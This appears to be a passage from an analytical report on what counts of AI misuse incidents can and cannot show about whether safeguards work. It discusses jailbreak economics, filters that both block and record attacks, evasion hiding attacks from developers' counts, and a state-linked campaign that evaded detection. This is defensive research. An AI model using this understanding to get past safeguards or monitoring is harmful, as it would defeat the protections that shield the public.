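Whether attempts are independent affects the pattern of incidents more than the average number. Suppose the six attempts that finish in the second half-year all rely on the same instructions from the assistant, which have a 10 per cent chance of being correct. If correct instructions guarantee success, the expected number of successes is still 0.6, but the chance of seeing none rises from 53 to 90 per cent. Assuming independence would then make a quiet period seem more informative than it is and understate the chance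 that all six attempts succeed. The average also changes if people learn from one another, since a novice who publishes a working method raises later novices' chances. But a first success that alarms the police may lower them.

By contrast, assuming that the safeguards collapse completely is pessimistic. Developers usually combine several safeguards so that, as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains, others may still work if one fails. For example, a developer may still be able to ban accounts after a jailbreak defeats the classifiers.

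The assumption that harm is slow is the least transferable. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks, and they concede that their argument is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. A one-month response would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such cases for future work. The fraud filter is one such case, because if it failed completely, frauds could rise from 30 to 100 a month almost at once, and a repair that took a month would come after 70 extra frauds. The company would at least see the failure in its figures quickly. With slow harms, the developer has more time to respond but gets less warning from incidents.

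Another difficulty with harms that have many possible routes is that no set of test requests can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If testers cannot get help with those, they probably cannot get help with the rest.

#### Uncertain inputs

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model. They also warn that overly cautious evaluations could raise false alarms and burden AI companies unnecessarily.

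If experts' estimates of the number of attempts and of the damage could each be ten times too high or too low, the estimated risk could be wrong by a factor of 100, which makes it hard to claim that the risk is below a particular threshold. But both inputs cancel out when the developer compares the same assistant with and without safeguards. In the example, the unguarded assistant is ten times as risky whatever the values of a and D. The uplift model is therefore better suited to detecting that safeguards have weakened than to establishing that they were good enough.

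The estimated uplift can also fall when the expected damage does not. Suppose that an open-weight model becomes available and gives novices the same 1 per cent chance of success after six months as the guarded assistant does. If the developer includes that model in its baseline, its own assistant's uplift falls from $6 million to zero, but the expected damage is still $12 million a year.

#### Later models

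*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the safety case, but a brief search found no developer that had published an application of the uplift model to a real product. Two later models of misuse risk take a similar approach and fill some of its gaps.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) lets AI increase the number of attacks as well as their chance of success. It also allows for attacks on larger and better defended victims, whereas Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Both additions would usually raise the estimated risk.

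*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides an attack into stages and multiplies their chances of success. This can lower the estimate for attacks that require physical work. If the physical stages succeed only one time in 50, even perfect instructions cannot give an attempt more than a 2 per cent chance of success, so a jailbreak could not raise that chance to 10 per cent. Clymer and colleagues' success curve can reflect this limit, but only if the experts who estimate it take the physical stages into account.

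### Continuous testing and the response deadline

Since incidents may come too late to serve as a warning, the developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case keeps testing after release. Its red team can spend months on a line of attack, search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them on black markets with the budget a novice might have. If testers suddenly need much less time to get past the safeguards, the estimated risk rises immediately, even though no novice has yet succeeded. The developer must then improve the safeguards or restrict access before the risk crosses the threshold.

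The developer's daily retraining also makes evasion more time-consuming. Suppose a new jailbreak takes seven hours to find, about as long as AISI's experts needed for one well-defended model. A novice who wants the assistant's help on 100 different days would spend seven hours on evasion if one jailbreak kept working, but 700 hours if each lasted only a day. The red team's test has to reproduce this effect. Otherwise, a tester could use a single jailbreak to get answers to the whole set of requests in an afternoon. The developer therefore also runs a repair whenever a tester has obtained three answers, which experts consider the most a novice could use in a day.

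The one-month deadline starts when the developer identifies the problem, not when attackers first exploit it. If the red team in the example finds the jailbreak two months late and the repair takes another month, the rate reaches 0.66 successes a year instead of 0.30.

Automation may help developers find jailbreaks. In October 2026 Anthropic compared its automated red-teaming system with participants in its bug bounties for biological weapons classifiers. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for 24 combinations in total. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own system, and a system that outperforms bounty hunters could still miss a jailbreak that criminals keep secret.

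Testing can also miss a safeguard that is not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not check any traffic on the platforms the company used for human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Testers who attacked only the public product would not have found this gap, however skilled they were. A promise to repair failures within a month offers little protection if a failure goes uncorrected for eleven months.

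Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers respond in time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers decide for themselves how quickly to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act on a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation should publish how long developers take to fix each model's jailbreaks. Others could then check whether a developer had met a response deadline, provided that the figures included reports the developer had ignored.

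Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows assessors to rate these as more severe, and Clymer and colleagues' safety case would require the developer to restrict access. Restricting access before anyone has been harmed is costly, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. But when harms develop slowly, a developer that waited for evidence of harm would usually miss its own deadline.

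## What a count of AI misuse incidents can show

Public counts of AI misuse come from two sources: databases that collect cases from news reports, and AI developers' accounts of the misuse they find on their own products. Neither was set up to test safeguards, and both totals can change even when the amount of misuse stays the same.

### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in November 2020, collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, takes its incident totals from this database. According to the security blog RockCyber, there were 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before, and 362 in 2025, up another 55 per cent. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 entries from February to April, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 more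 from May to July.

New entries often record older events. Of the first 122 entries in the May to July batch, only 41 are dated within those three months, and one dates from 2020. Atherton noticed AI-made videos around Kosovo's election and then searched the local press for earlier cases. Partly as a result, 14 of the batch's 25 entries on political influence concern Kosovo. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs.

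Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that late additions also change the totals for past years. Recent months therefore tend to show fewer incidents than they will a year later. A developer that introduces a safeguard in January and checks the database in April may see a decline that disappears as later entries are added.

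Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, classified a random sample of 200 entries and found that most involved unintended harm rather than misuse, including 89 in which an AI system failed, for example by making an error. In 48 cases, the public facts did not show whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or used one designed for harm, such as an app that undresses people in photographs. Better safeguards on ordinary models would not reduce harm from such apps, so a total that includes both kinds of case can hide a safeguard's success.

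The database also counts large and small operations equally. The May to July batch has one entry for a platform reportedly used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds, and one for scammers who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for money. Hoffmann adds that journalists, who supply the reports, favour attention-grabbing cases. If they lose interest in a common scam, the count can fall while the scam continues.

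More news about AI can raise the count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor with about 19,565 incidents and hazards drawn from news articles. It says incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Growing use also raises the count. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, the rise from 233 to 362 incidents would mean 22 per cent fewer incidents for the same amount of use.

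A trend within a category can also result from a change in how incidents are classified. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models to sort the database's entries, because there are too many for people to classify carefully. A change of model could move cases from one category to another.

### What developers report

Developers can see attempts that never reach the news. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and influence campaigns. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Its previous threat reports came out in March, August and November 2025, so counting cases by publication date would produce a ten-month gap that reflects only the publishing schedule.

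Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second. They think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample cannot show whether bans became more common.

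OpenAI reports networks of accounts, and has disrupted more than 40 since 2024, according to the news site Parameter. One network may include many accounts, so the two companies' totals are not comparable.

AI incident databases do not provide an independent check on developers, because their entries can come from developers' own reports. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts the company had banned, and the case became Incident 1580 in the AI Incident Database. If developers published more such reports, the database would show more misuse.

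In its September report, Anthropic also said it had found no malicious hacking with Claude Fable 5, which is guarded by classifiers, or with the related Mythos models. It found such hacking only with its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The classifiers may be the reason. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the period the report covers, and hackers whom the classifiers blocked could still get help from Opus 4.8. A hacker who evaded the classifiers might also be missing from Anthropic's records.

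### When the same filter blocks and counts

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources as ways of finding misuse. Anthropic has also said it uses classifiers, which can block harmful requests, to find accounts to investigate. An attacker who evades these classifiers may avoid being blocked and also be left out of the incident count.

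Suppose the chatbot company's filter stops 70 of the 100 frauds attempted each month. It lets 20 through but marks them for review, and it misses 10. Then fraudsters find a wording that hides half of all their attempts from the filter.

| Each month | Before the new wording | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts blocked | 70 | 35 |
| Let through but marked for review | 20 | 10 |
| Missed | 10 | 55 |
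| Frauds the company records | 20 | 10 |
| Actual frauds | 30 | 65 |

Recorded frauds halve while actual frauds more than double. Blocked attempts halve as well, so the manager may conclude that fraudsters are losing interest.

A second source of reports would expose the problem. If banks trace one fraud in five to the chatbot, they find 6 a month before the change and 13 after it, while the company's own count falls. The overlap between the two lists also gives an estimate of the total. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

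total ≈ (number on the first list × number on the second list) / number on both lists

Before the change, 4 frauds would be on both lists on average, giving an estimated total of 20 × 6 / 4 = 30 frauds. Afterwards, 2 would be on both, giving an estimate of 10 × 13 / 2 = 65. The method works only if the two sources find frauds independently. If banks mostly trace crude messages that the filter also marks, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

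Attackers can also evade the second source. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild it until they no longer detected it. Another group used a stolen access key for an AI service to attack organisations for about three weeks, so its requests could have looked like the key owner's.

When an operation uses models from several developers, each developer sees only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI could count the prompts but not the videos made from them.

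### The espionage campaign reported in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how much can remain uncertain about a case even after a developer publishes it. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The company published the case about two months after detecting it.

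The safeguards did not stop the campaign from starting. Anthropic says the group went unnoticed long enough to launch the attack, and that the attack's sustained nature eventually triggered detection. The company gives no start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group went unnoticed. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations a second. A slower campaign might have lasted longer or never been recorded. Logan Graham, who leads a research team at Anthropic, told Congress that the group had invested heavily in getting around both safeguards and detection, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

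The handful of break-ins is a minimum, because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. It found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for further work. If those teams did not use Claude, Anthropic could not see what they did.

Investigators of a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so other organisations can look for the same intruder. Anthropic published none. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore could not tell whether they had been victims too. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company shared indicators privately with firms and research labs that have agreements with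 it. Those recipients could check parts of the account that the public could not.

Later records of the case add little independent evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) relied on Anthropic's account when it asked the company to testify. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, cites only Anthropic's account for every technique. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the case with 34 press reports, including Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

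Some retellings also exaggerated Anthropic's account. CyberScoop wrote that Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, but that was roughly the number targeted. Representative Josh Brecheen told a US House hearing that such attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction", although Anthropic had estimated that people did 10 to 20 per cent of the work.

Anthropic's account may well be accurate, since publishing it meant admitting that the safeguards had failed. But it cannot show how many similar campaigns went undetected. The count also depends on the unit. The database records this campaign as one incident, but counting by target gives about 30 attempts and at least a handful of incidents.

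### Rare harm and frequent fraud

For the gravest harms, even a perfect record would show little for a long time. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is:

P(no incidents) = e^(−λT)

If incidents happen at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is about 5 per cent. A developer that has had no incidents in three years can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one a year. More generally, after T years without an incident, the upper bound is about 3/T incidents a year.

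Suppose the true rate is 0.1 incidents a year without a safeguard and 0.02 with it, so the safeguard prevents four incidents in five. The last column of the table shows the probability of a clean record with the safeguard divided by the probability without it.

| Clean years | 95% upper bound on incidents a year | Probability without the safeguard | Probability with it | Evidence for the safeguard |
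|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.08 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1.27 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 37 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 19 to 1 |

A manager who starts out thinking the safeguard is equally likely to work this well or to do nothing should be 56 per cent confident in it after three clean years. Reaching 95 per cent takes a ratio of about 20 to 1, or just over 37 clean years. Even a safeguard that works has less than a 50 per cent chance of producing a clean record that long.

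A single incident in three years would be more informative. It would be 3.9 times as likely with a safeguard that does nothing as with one that works, so it would lower the manager's confidence in the safeguard from 50 to 20 per cent.

These calculations assume that somebody detects every incident. If people detect only half, the wait for a ratio of 20 to 1 doubles to 75 years. Slow attempts weaken the evidence further. In the simulated jailbreak, months might pass before any affected attempt finished. Ten developers could together accumulate 37 clean years in less than four, but their records would be comparable only if each faced a similar risk. Attackers who choose the least guarded model would leave the other nine with clean records that show little about their safeguards.

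Fraud is common enough that chance matters much less. If the company's recorded frauds rise from an average of 30 a month to 60, comparing the month before with the month after will show a statistically significant increase about nine times in ten. If they rise from 30 to only 40, comparing six months before with six months after will show one about eight times in ten. But if gangs commit frauds in batches of five, the same comparisons need five times as many months of data.

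More data reduces only the error due to chance. If fraudsters have hidden half of their attempts from the filter, several years of monthly figures will make the company's estimate more precise but will still leave out that half.

### Signs that may appear before incidents

Getting past a safeguard can become faster and less expensive while recorded incidents stay at zero. AISI has published jailbreak times, and FAR.AI has published cost estimates. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) reports that researchers claimed to have beaten a new system's safeguards one day after its release. Such figures depend on the testers as well as the safeguard, and they can make a model look safer than it is once attackers can copy a bypass.

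Criminal-market prices for safeguard bypasses could reveal bypasses that testers have not found, but no one seems to publish a regular series of these prices. A falling price could mean that bypasses have become easier to find, or that buyers no longer want them because an unguarded model offers the same help. Sellers may also advertise bypasses that never worked.

Blocked attempts far outnumber severe incidents, but developers' threat reports mostly describe banned accounts and selected cases. A fall in blocked attempts may mean that attackers gave up, moved elsewhere or learned to evade the filter, while a rise may come from more attackers, more tries by each one or more false alarms. A developer could check its filter by sending it the same harmful test requests every week. If the filter started to miss them, a fall in blocked attempts would probably mean that it was missing more attacks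 too. Even if it still caught them all, it could be missing a new technique.

Near misses are attempts that get past the AI safeguard but fail later, like most of the attempted break-ins in the 2025 espionage campaign. If there were ten near misses for every severe incident, and the safeguard reduced both by the same proportion, a record with no near misses would reach a ratio of 20 to 1 in less than four years instead of 37. But the published AI Index totals combine near misses with actual harm. Near misses can also seem to increase when a developer investigates more thoroughly, even if attackers are no more active.

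Outside testers can measure how much a company's own monitoring misses, because they know how many of their attempts succeeded. GAO's covert test of four chatbots suggested that companies may miss some successful attempts, and a larger test could estimate what share they miss. Suppose testers got past a company's fraud filter 40 times and the company noticed 10 of them. If real fraud were equally hard to notice, 30 recorded frauds a month would mean about 120 actual ones. The result would apply only to the safeguards in place on the day of the test. If the testers were clumsier than real fraudsters, it would also make the company's monitoring look better than it is.

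## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Incidents fell after most of the safeguards that researchers tracked for years, but incidents stayed low for about six weeks in one case and more than ten years in another. The table compares all seven cases. Immobilisers and chip cards have separate rows because criminals responded to them differently.

| Case | What researchers counted | Coverage | What changed | Length of the low period | Rebound |
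|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccination in Muyinga, Burundi | Reported cases | 68% of children by the age of two | Children without immunity accumulated | About 7 years | Partial: half the 1980 rate across Burundi |
| New software versions | Publicly reported flaws | No separate safeguard | Attackers learned the program | Median of 110 days | Discovery about 1.5 times as fast after the first flaw |
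| Booter seizures, December 2022 | Weekly attacks | About half of working booters | Customers found other sellers | About 6 weeks | Complete, and above the old level in one count |
| Engine immobilisers in the Netherlands | Car thefts | 20% of new cars in 1994, almost 90% of all cars by 2010 | Some thieves turned to older cars, and a few later defeated the device | At least 10 years | None by 2008, when the figures end |
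| Chip and PIN in Britain | Money lost to card fraud | Equipped shops, but not remote purchases | Fraudsters used copied cards abroad, and online shopping grew | Under 4 years for all losses, 20 years so far in shops | All losses 21% above the 2004 level by 2008 |
| Classifiers on Claude Fable 5 | Reported bypasses | Requests in a few dangerous subjects | Researchers found a bypass, and Anthropic added a classifier | 3 days before withdrawal | Unknown |
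| Guarded and unguarded AI models | Success and cost of test attacks | Only the better guarded models | Users can switch, and open-weight models catch up | An estimated 4 to 7 months for new hacking skills | Unknown |
| Simulated safeguard failure | Expected harm | All users of one assistant | A universal jailbreak removed the protection | 3 months after the failure | Up to the level of an unguarded assistant |

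The first five rows use real counts. The times in the AI rows come from a three-day release, an estimate of how quickly open-weight models catch up, and a simulation. None of the AI cases includes a measured fall in misuse followed by a measured rise. The table also cannot show how often early declines last, because no one counts incidents for long under most safeguards, and researchers may prefer to study safeguards with striking results.

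In the older cases, rates stayed low for about as long as the slowest step in the recovery took. In Muyinga that step was the birth of enough susceptible children, for booters it was customers' search for new sellers, and for immobilisers it was finding a technical way past the device. Card fraudsters had a much shorter wait because they could already use stolen details online. Three months of low rates would therefore be a good result for a booter takedown, but we would learn almost nothing about an immobiliser from the same period.

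Once attackers have completed the slow step, incidents can rise abruptly. *Blood in the Water* looks for honeymoons outside software, including in Needham-Schroeder, a protocol computers use to identify each other. After a long quiet period, a researcher published an attack on it in 1995, and four more attacks followed in 1996 and four in 1997. These are counts of papers, so they may partly reflect researchers' interest, and the paper calls its analysis cursory.

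Even a well-documented pattern may not hold for a particular product. In Clark and colleagues' data, the share of software versions with a honeymoon ranged from 49 per cent in 2004, about what a constant rate of discovery would produce, to 71 per cent in 2002.

### A small model of the count

The following model is an illustration and does not come from a published study. It extends the formula for coverage and block rate by allowing blocked attackers to succeed elsewhere:

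incidents = A × [1 − c × e × (1 − s)]

A is the number of attempts, c is coverage, e is the block rate and s is the share of blocked attackers who succeed by another route. Suppose fraudsters make 100 attempts a month and 80 of them meet the company's filter. The filter blocks 90 per cent of those 80, and no blocked fraudster succeeds by another route. That leaves 100 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 28 frauds a month. The table shows three ways the safeguard could then weaken.

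| What happens | Attempts that meet the filter | Attempts it blocks | Blocked attackers who succeed elsewhere | All frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 80 | 72 | 0 | 28 |
| The block rate halves | 80 | 36 | 0 | 64 |
| Coverage halves | 40 | 36 | 0 | 64 |
| Half of blocked attackers find another route | 80 | 72 | 36 | 64 |

The total is 64 each time because the formula multiplies c, e and 1 − s, so halving any of them has the same effect. Someone who knows only that frauds rose from 28 to 64 cannot tell whether fraudsters learned to beat the filter, the company left a product uncovered, or blocked fraudsters went elsewhere. Smaller losses in all three factors can together have nearly the same effect. If coverage and the block rate each fall by a fifth, and a fifth of blocked fraudsters succeed elsewhere, frauds reach 63.

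The company can check the block rate by sending test requests, and it can check coverage by listing the products that use the filter. But its records won't include the 36 frauds if they succeed on a rival's chatbot.

How large s becomes depends on what alternatives attackers have and how hard it is to switch. Van Ours and Vollaard point out that car thieves had been using a method they knew well, so any alternative would take time and effort to learn. The closure of HackForums' booter marketplace also left customers without an equally good substitute. According to Collier and colleagues, a replacement forum had almost 800 members when it closed in April 2018, and later forums with the same name did not become popular.

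### Changes in the number of attempts

An increase in attempts can look like a failing safeguard. If attempts double to 200 a month, a filter that works as well as before lets through 56 frauds instead of 28. Attempts would double in about 16 months if they grew by 1 per cent a week, the rate Collier and colleagues found for denial-of-service attacks.

If attempts double and the safeguard also weakens in one of the three ways in the table, there are 128 frauds, more than the 100 there would have been at the start with no filter. In this model, incidents can exceed 100 only if attempts increase, because with A fixed at 100, at worst every attempt succeeds. Attempts would have to grow 3.6-fold to bring incidents back to 100 with an intact safeguard, but only 1.6-fold with a weakened one.

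British card fraud did rebound past its old level, and the model suggests that displacement alone did not cause this. The growth of online shopping could explain the extra attempts. The comparison is loose because the industry measured fraud in money, and a displaced fraudster could have stolen more online than in a shop.

Deterrence works in the opposite direction, by reducing A. If half the fraudsters stop trying, an intact filter lets through 14 frauds and a weakened one lets through 32. A company that deters half its fraudsters while its filter's block rate halves would see frauds rise from 28 to 32, and might conclude that little had changed. Britain's advertisements against booters seem to have worked through deterrence, since they stopped attacks on British targets from growing without closing any booter.

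Deterrence also changes the mix of people who keep trying. Suppose a filter covers every attempt and blocks 95 per cent of those by casual fraudsters but only 50 per cent of those by committed ones. If 60 of 100 attempts are casual, the filter blocks 77 per cent of attempts overall and 23 frauds succeed. If half of the casual fraudsters then give up, the block rate falls to 69 per cent, although the filter is no weaker and successful frauds fall slightly, to about 21.5.

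The booter market may have changed in a similar way. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed participants. After the second round of seizures, visits to the booters that had reopened after the first round fell by 70 per cent but recovered within two weeks. They interpret this as a sign that a smaller, more committed group of users remained.

### What repairs can restore

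Repairing a bypass restores the block rate. If a bypass halves e for one week in every four, frauds average 37 a month instead of 28. If each repair takes two weeks instead of one, the average rises to 46. A company that counts frauds by the month might see a steady 37 and never notice that its filter was half as effective for one week each month.

Repairing a filter prevents less fraud when blocked fraudsters can succeed elsewhere. Restoring the block rate from 45 to 90 per cent prevents 36 frauds a month if s, the share of blocked fraudsters who succeed elsewhere, is zero, but only 18 if s is one half. The repair also doesn't stop attempts that never reach the filter.

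### What the model leaves out

The model treats each month independently of earlier ones, so nothing can accumulate during the quiet period as susceptible children did in Muyinga. If blocked fraudsters were waiting for a new jailbreak, A would have to rise temporarily to represent their return.

It also counts every attempt that the safeguard misses as an equally serious incident, though something else may stop the attempt or limit the damage. Clymer and colleagues describe measures that make society more resilient, such as using AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, or less harmful if they do, but they don't make an AI model's safeguards harder to evade. Harm could therefore fall while a safeguard was getting worse.

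The formula's most important omission is that attackers choose how much effort to make. It treats e as a given number, but e depends partly on whether getting past the safeguard is worth the trouble.

#### A game between a filter and a spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this choice for spam. Their spammer can disguise a message as honest mail, but each alteration has a cost. He works out the cheapest set of alterations that would get the message past the filter, and makes them only if:

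cost of the alterations < gain from getting the message through

The test used 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and, in the simplest version, lost one unit for each alteration. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer adapted, blocking about 80 per cent, and missed all 481 afterwards. A filter designed to anticipate the spammer's best response missed 93, which brought the block rate back to about 80 per cent.

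The spammer was less successful when he could make only changes that roughly preserved a message's meaning. Under that limit, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the improved one missed 164.

The improved filter had exact figures for the spammer's costs and gains. It also had the advantage of moving last, against a spammer who assumed the filter took no account of him. Dalvi and colleagues accept that neither side is likely to know so much in practice, so a real developer should expect a less complete recovery.

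Protecting honest users also let more spam through. When Dalvi and colleagues penalized blocking an honest message 100 times as heavily, the ordinary filter missed 165 spam messages instead of 94, even without any adaptation by spammers. A company that loosens a filter to reduce false alarms can cause part of a rebound itself.

When the game continued for more rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The filter learned to associate the spammer's most recent disguises with spam, so he dropped them. Later filters were trained only on the latest messages, so they no longer made that association, and he could use the old disguises again. A developer that retrains a classifier on new jailbreaks should therefore keep testing it against old ones.

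#### What the choice of effort adds

The spammer's rule implies that a block rate can stay high until the balance of costs and gains changes, and then fall quickly. Suppose that getting past the company's filter takes £50 of a fraudster's effort per fraud, and that a successful fraud brings in £40. Nobody tries, and the count stays low. If the manager then puts a more capable model behind the same filter, and its more convincing messages bring in £60 per fraud, getting past the filter becomes worthwhile. The manager could not have foreseen this from three months of low counts, because few fraudsters had any reason to try during that time. Real fraudsters differ in their costs and gains, so the change would probably be less sudden.

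The cost of each evasion can also fall. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer pays for each altered message, but a fraudster who develops a jailbreak can use it many times. A jailbreak that costs £5,000 to develop adds £50 to the cost of each fraud if it is used for 100 frauds, but only £5 if it is used for 1,000. Large gangs, which commit more frauds, would therefore be the first to adapt.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) describes an attacker who weighs the benefit of an attack against the consequences of being detected, and a defender who weighs catching attacks against raising false alarms. Such an attacker might accept a smaller gain to remain unnoticed, which could keep recorded incidents low even when the safeguard blocks little. *Adversarial classification* (2018) drops Dalvi and colleagues' assumption that each side knows what the other stands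 to gain or lose. That is closer to the position of AI developers, who rarely know who is trying to misuse their models or how much those people stand to gain.

Dalvi and colleagues' game does not predict how long a low period will last, because its rounds have no fixed length. A round could take an afternoon for someone rewording a chatbot prompt or years for a car thief.

### When to expect a rebound

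The cases and the models suggest several conditions under which an early decline is likely to be misleading.

- **Attackers have had little time or reason to adapt.** They may still be learning a new product, as with software, or may not yet have found another supplier, as with booters.
- **A good substitute already exists or is getting better.** Card fraudsters could shop online from the start, and users of a guarded AI model may soon have an open-weight alternative.
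- **Something accumulates during the quiet period.** In Muyinga it was children without immunity. In AI misuse it could be people waiting for a jailbreak.
- **Coverage is still growing.** This can keep incidents falling after the block rate has begun to drop.
- **Attempts take longer than the period of observation.** In the simulated safeguard failure, months could pass before any affected attempt finished.
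- **The safeguard also does the counting.** Attackers who learn to evade it then disappear from the record too.

A decline is more likely to last under other conditions.

- **The safeguard covers most of the alternatives as well as the original target.** Immobilisers became standard in all new European cars, and chip terminals abroad eventually made copied British cards much less useful.
- **Most attackers are opportunists.** Joyriders gave up more readily than professional car thieves did.
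- **Getting past the safeguard costs more than it is worth, and will continue to.** A cheaper bypass or a more capable model could change this.
- **Skilled people have tried to defeat the safeguard for a long time and failed.** A filter's age is good evidence only if people have been attacking it.
- **Somebody repairs new bypasses quickly and will keep doing so.** Otherwise the block rate may fall as soon as the repairs stop.

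These conditions do not matter equally in every case. Substitutes are the greatest concern for the fraud filter, since a failure of the filter itself should soon show up in banks' records.

Good substitutes for the most dangerous skills of a model like Claude Fable 5 may be months away, so its classifiers can prevent more harm until they are bypassed. But the people who most want those skills may be willing to spend months looking for a bypass, and if they found one, it would be slow to show up in incident data.
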